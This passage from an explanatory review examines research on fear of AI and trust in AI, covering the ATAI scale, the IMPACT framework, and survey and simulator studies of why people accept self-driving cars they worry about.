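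Knowledge of AI is different from confidence with technology. A retired engineer may be able to fix any device in the house but know little about language models, while a translator may have learned a great deal about them because she became worried when her clients started using them. The survey also found that people who produce texts, analyses or computer code worry much more than those whose work depends on being physically present. The first group probably also knows more about AI, so some of the link between knowledge and worry may reflect people's jobs. Comparing well-informed and less informed people in the same occupation would show how much of the link remains.

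The outcome differs too. TU Darmstadt asked about people's own jobs, whereas the ATAI's job-loss item is about jobs in general and makes up only a third of the fear score. A confident programmer who answers 3 to "I fear artificial intelligence", 2 to the statement on destroying humankind and 9 to the one on job losses would have a fear score of about 4.7. A nervous nurse who answers 6, 5 and 7 would score 6. The programmer is less afraid of AI by this measure, even though she expects more job losses.

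The survey and the 2023 result can therefore both be right, and probably are. But the survey does count against the broader claim, often drawn from such results, that fear of AI comes mostly from unfamiliarity and that training would cure it. Training might well make a nervous user less afraid of chatbots in general, but it might also teach an accountant how much of her work a chatbot can already do. The Turkish trainee teachers who rated their AI knowledge higher were less anxious, but they were preparing for a job that still depends heavily on being physically present.

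A link that held when most people knew AI as a voice assistant may also weaken once AI can do a large part of their work. TU Darmstadt found that worries about job security had risen in every occupational group since 2025. Researchers who use the ATAI could check whether the link has weakened by reporting the job-loss item separately from the other two fear items, and by asking people about their own job as well as jobs in general.

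### What the IMPACT framework predicts

Montag's own answer to such differences is a framework that makes room for all of them. Montag and colleagues (2024), in *Considering the IMPACT framework to understand the AI-well-being-complex from an interdisciplinary perspective*, proposed that the effect of AI on people's well-being depends on an interplay of five kinds of variable, and Naiseh and colleagues apply the same idea to attitudes:

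- **Modality:** what kind of AI it is, for example how interactive or autonomous.
- **Person:** the user's age, gender, personality and technological self-efficacy, among other things.
- **Area:** the product or field in which people use it, such as health care or the military.
- **Culture:** the setting, which may shape attitudes to AI.
- **Transparency:** how far people can understand what the system does.

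The framework is a useful checklist, because it would remind a researcher who had surveyed only German students about only ChatGPT how much they had held constant. But it fits opposite results too easily to be a good theory. If self-efficacy predicts trust in Brazil and barely does in Japan, that can be taken to show that culture matters, and if it predicts trust equally everywhere, that can be taken to show that the person matters. Naiseh and colleagues call their survey a test of parts of the framework, but it is hard to think of a result from that survey that would have counted against it.

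Montag and colleagues also expect high transparency to elicit trust, but this claim is more open to challenge. In both Swiss samples, people who felt they understood ChatGPT better did not trust it significantly more once the researchers controlled for the other perceptions. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because everyone was rating the same opaque system. The studies compared people's sense of understanding, not more and less transparent AI. A fair test would randomly assign people to use the same system with or without explanations of its answers. If the explanations helped people understand the answers and trust stayed the same, or fell because people could now see the system's mistakes, the claim would be wrong, at least for that system.

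The word "interplay" also implies that the five kinds of variable interact. If they do, the effect of self-efficacy should change with the culture or the type of AI. The evidence so far is mixed. Self-efficacy had almost the same links with attitudes in the UK and Arab samples, although average attitudes differed widely. Among Cvetkovic and colleagues' twelve countries, the link between confidence and trust differed at least between Brazil and Japan.

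A stricter test would use half of a large international sample to build two statistical models of attitudes to AI. One would add up the influences of person, culture and the rest, while the other would let each influence depend on the others. Researchers would then compare how well the two models predicted attitudes in the other half. If the simpler model did just as well, attitudes would still depend on many things, but the framework would not need its central idea that these influences interact.

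## Why do people accept self-driving cars that they fear?

Many people say they worry about self-driving cars but would use one. Most likely, the benefits they expect, such as a cheaper trip or an hour free for work, influence them more than their fear does. But the evidence is weaker than it first appears, and most Americans still say they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car.

Montag has addressed the subject only briefly. His group's surveys asked people whether they trusted a self-driving car or would use one, and two co-authors of his 2023 paper, Johannes Kraus and Martin Baumann, study trust in automated driving. The best-known study of fear and adoption is a 2023 paper by two other researchers, Federico Cugurullo and Ransford Acheampong.

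### Worry and willingness in Dublin

Cugurullo and Acheampong collected 1,233 responses from Dublin residents in 2018. They told respondents that AI drives an autonomous car entirely and that the passenger has no control over it. People aged 18 to 24 were over-represented, at 44% of the sample compared with 13% of the city's population. This probably matters little for the main results, because worries and intentions differed little by age.

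A large majority worried that the cars would hit cyclists, pedestrians or cars with human drivers, that hackers would break into them, and that the technology would malfunction. Depending on the hazard, 26% to 32% chose the highest of five levels of worry. Over 30% of women chose that level for every hazard, compared with about 20% of men.

Respondents also said whether they would use an autonomous car as their main means of transport in the city once they could. 39% said yes, 39% said no and 22% were neutral. Cugurullo and Acheampong summarize this as a willingness to adopt the technology as soon as possible, which is too strong for an even split. But the question was only about people's main means of transport, so someone who would happily take a driverless taxi home once a month could honestly have answered no.

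Respondents also expected many benefits. Most thought the cars would be easy to use and end the stress of driving, and many looked forward to working or chatting on the way. They expected less congestion, lower carbon emissions and more mobility for people who cannot drive. Only a minority thought using such a car would raise their status.

A strong majority also expected autonomous cars to save lives, although collisions were among their main worries. A person can believe that these cars will kill fewer people than human drivers do and still worry about the remaining crashes, especially if she would be riding with no way to brake.

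### Do benefits outweigh fear?

Cugurullo and Acheampong explain their results with a framework called Scale, named after a pair of scales. In this framework, a commuter who is thinking about an autonomous car is afraid of specific threats, such as a crash or a hacker. She then considers what the car would do for her, her city and the world. Drawing on older theories of why people adopt technology, the framework includes whether the car would help her achieve something she wants, whether it is useful and easy to use, and what it would do for her status and image. If the benefits outweigh her fear, she intends to use the car, though she is still afraid of it.

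This is plausible, but the survey doesn't test it, because the researchers compare totals for the whole sample. Suppose that 70% of a sample is worried and 39% is willing. Those totals are possible if all of the unworried 30% are willing, in which case only 9% of the sample is both worried and willing, and fear deters most of the people who feel it. They are also possible if everyone who is willing is worried, in which case fear doesn't seem to deter anyone.

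Cugurullo and Acheampong conclude that fear has very little impact on people's intention to use self-driving cars. But they also found that women were more worried than men and less willing to use the cars, which suggests that fear does matter, although some other difference between men and women could explain both results. They also argue that the benefits people see outnumber their fears, but that count depends on how many benefits and dangers the researchers chose to ask about.

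Since every respondent answered both sets of questions, the Dublin data could provide a better test by showing whether, among equally worried people, those who expect more benefits are more willing to use the cars. Park, Kim and Moon (2025) made this kind of comparison in *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?*, using a July 2019 survey of 2,000 South Koreans. The right-hand column below compares people who are alike on the other predictors and on gender, age, income and education.

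| Predictor | Correlation with acceptance of autonomous cars | Coefficient with the rest held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Positive image of robots | .46 | .27 |
| Perceived benefit of AI robots | .38 | .20 |
| Trust in AI robots and their makers | .28 | .03 (not significant) |
| Knowledge of AI robots | .22 | −.01 (not significant) |
| Perceived risk of AI robots | −.16 | −.05 |

(The paper prints the last correlation as −1.55, which is impossible, so −.155 is presumably what it should be.)

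Perceived benefit predicted acceptance about four times as strongly as perceived risk did, which supports the idea behind Scale. Trust lost nearly all its predictive power once the researchers held the other variables constant, because people who trusted AI robots also tended to see benefits in them and have a good image of them. Trust may still matter if it leads people to expect benefits, but as with the 2023 mediation result, a single survey can't show whether it does.

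### Worry about crashes and fear of AI

The Korean risk questions were about robots, not cars. One was whether a future dominated by AI robots would be a disaster for humanity, which is close to the ATAI item on AI destroying humankind. The Dublin survey covered hazards on the road. A person can easily have one of these fears without the other. For example, a cyclist may be very worried about a driverless van at a junction without ever having thought about the end of humankind, while a researcher who expects AI to destroy humankind might feel safe in a driverless taxi.

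General fear of AI seems to be a weak deterrent. When Montag's group validated the ATAI, fear was only weakly related to willingness to use self-driving cars and other AI products, and acceptance was a better predictor. The Korean correlations for risk and benefit show the same pattern. But the Dublin respondents reported worrying about crashes, and none of these figures measure how much that worry deters people.

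Some of those worries may not put people off riding in the car. Someone who worries that autonomous cars will hit cyclists may still feel quite safe inside one. That alone could explain why people in a sample worry a lot but are still fairly willing to ride.

Job losses, the subject of another ATAI item, may work in a similar way. According to UC San Diego's *Americans Don’t Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash*, about 85% of Americans expect widespread autonomous vehicles to cost jobs in ride-hailing and delivery work. But most passengers would not lose their own jobs. When Park and colleagues asked Koreans how they would feel about driverless taxis if they were taxi drivers, the average answer was 5.2 on an 11-point scale. Their acceptance of autonomous cars in general averaged about 7.3, also on an 11-point scale.

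### Anxiety before the first drive

In an earlier experiment, Kraus, Baumann and colleagues studied fear closer to the moment of use. At Ulm University's driving simulator, 47 people with an average age of 27 answered questionnaires about their personality, including general self-efficacy and self-esteem, and about how anxious they felt at that moment. They then learned about an automated driving system, drove with it on a simulated motorway for about five minutes, and rated their trust in it.

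People who had been more anxious beforehand trusted the system less afterwards. The correlation was −.40, with a 95% interval of roughly −.62 to −.13 in a sample of this size. People with more self-efficacy and self-esteem were less anxious and more trusting, and anxiety accounted statistically for much of the link between these traits and trust:

| Trait | Correlation with trust | Indirect effect through anxiety | 95% interval of the indirect effect |
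|---|---|---|---|
| General self-efficacy | .29 | .20 | .02 to .40 |
| Self-esteem | .37 | .25 | .03 to .48 |

Both intervals barely exclude zero. When the researchers put all the personality traits into one model, only the indirect effect of self-esteem remained significant, so self-efficacy may have mattered mainly because confident people also tend to think well of themselves.

The 2023 survey treated trust as the mediator and fear as an outcome, while the simulator study treated anxiety as the mediator and trust as the outcome. These orders don't contradict each other, because the studies measured different kinds of trust and fear. The survey measured people's general propensity to trust and their fear of AI as an attitude. The simulator study measured trust in one system after people had used it, and anxiety as a passing state.

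Both could be parts of one longer causal chain. People with a low propensity to trust automation might feel more anxious before they try a new system, and then trust it less because of this anxiety. Kraus and colleagues did not measure propensity to trust, so their study can't confirm this. A low propensity might also cause both the anxiety and the distrust, with the anxiety itself having no effect on trust.

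Unlike in a one-time survey, participants in the simulator study reported their anxiety before the drive, so trust formed during the drive cannot have caused it. But it is unclear what they were anxious about. The researchers interpret the answers as anxiety about being introduced to an unfamiliar system, yet participants answered before they learned about the system. Some may have been nervous about the laboratory or an exam the next day.

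### Are anxious people more willing to be driven?

Qu, Sun and Ge found that, among 527 people in China, those who were generally more anxious were more willing to adopt self-driving cars. If anxiety lowers trust, we would expect the opposite. The researchers suggested that anxious drivers may fear their own mistakes more than the machine's, and so be glad to hand over control.

*As Long as I Don't Have to Drive Myself* (Schandl and Hudecek, 2024) tested this explanation on 253 bus passengers in Regensburg, Germany. About half rode an autonomous bus, and the other half rode an electric bus with a human driver. Passengers answered questions about their general anxiety, fear of giving up control, and intention to use the same kind of bus in future.

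Across the whole sample, more anxious passengers were slightly more willing. Each extra point on the eight-point anxiety scale was associated with .09 points more willingness on a five-point scale. The difference was .10 points among passengers with a human driver, which fell just short of statistical significance, and .01 points among passengers on the autonomous bus.

The overall result is therefore almost no evidence about autonomous vehicles. Passengers on the conventional bus were more anxious and more willing than those on the autonomous bus, so combining the groups would create a link between anxiety and willingness even if neither group had one. Judging by the published averages, about two fifths of the overall link comes from this difference, and nearly all the rest comes from passengers on the conventional bus. Schandl and Hudecek nevertheless conclude that autonomous buses seem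 particularly attractive to anxious people.

Fear of giving up control did not explain the link either. The explanation requires anxious people to be less afraid of giving up control, but among passengers on the autonomous bus they were more afraid. The bus is an imperfect test, however, because Qu and colleagues were writing about people who would otherwise drive themselves, while a bus passenger gives up control whoever is driving. The autonomous bus also went no faster than 18 km/h, and a human operator could take over remotely. Anxious drivers might still welcome a self-driving car, but the results from these passengers provide no evidence that they would.

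### What people think now that they can ride

When the Dublin respondents answered in 2018, hardly anyone could take a driverless taxi. Passengers can now do so in several American and Chinese cities, but most Americans are still wary. In a 2025 survey by the motoring organization AAA, six in ten said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and only 13% said they would trust one, up from 9% a year earlier (*For Many Americans, Concept of Self-Driving Is Cause for Concern*). In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026, 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*).

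People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea of riding in one than people who haven't. In the Pew survey, 40% of past riders would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. Batur and Pendyala found a similar gap in *America meets the self-driving car*, a survey of 8,567 adults from early 2026. About 72% of past riders would be at least somewhat comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of other people.

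People who are already comfortable with self-driving cars may be more likely to choose to ride in them, so a link between riding and comfort doesn't show that a ride reduces fear. Batur and Pendyala's figures imply that about one in five of the people who felt comfortable had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with about one in forty of the rest. That difference is plausible even if riding changes nobody's mind. Past riders were also much more likely to have a graduate degree, and graduates were more comfortable with the cars in general.

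A better approach is to question the same people before and after a ride. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploration of Users’ Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, took 30 people on their first driverless taxi ride, about 40 minutes through ordinary traffic in Guangzhou. Their trust rose by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.34 to 1.13). Willingness to use and pay for such taxis rose clearly only among the men. Two experimenters sat in the car, which may have reassured the passengers or encouraged polite answers, and the study had no comparison group.

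Every ride in that study went smoothly, which is a weak reason for greater trust. If a driverless taxi crashed once in 10,000 trips, 9,999 out of 10,000 first-time passengers would still feel reassured. A ride can show someone that the car brakes gently and stops at red lights, but accident statistics are needed to know how often it crashes. Trust that grows after one good trip is therefore not necessarily better matched to how safe the car is.

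Low fares also give Chinese passengers a reason to ride. Cai and Wang (2025), in *From Trial to Deployment*, put the heavily subsidized fares in Wuhan at roughly a third of normal taxi fares. They asked 336 people to rank ways of making ten trips across the city. Sensitivity to cost was among the strongest predictors of choosing the driverless taxi. The choices were hypothetical, but 60% of the respondents had used the actual service.

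In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 driverless taxi passengers aged 19 to 29 in Chinese cities. Here too, low cost was among the main reasons passengers gave for trying the taxis, along with curiosity and recommendations from people they knew. Some thought the cars were safer than human drivers because they drive cautiously and obey the law, while others felt anxious about having less control. The anxious passengers had still taken a ride, so in this study some of the same people both feared the cars and used them, which the Dublin totals could not show.

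Anxious passengers may also accept the cars but not a complete loss of control. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, three in four Americans wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong, and past riders wanted this about as often as people who had never ridden. Respondents in the Dublin survey were told that they would have no control at all, so some of the 39% who said no might have accepted a car with a brake pedal.
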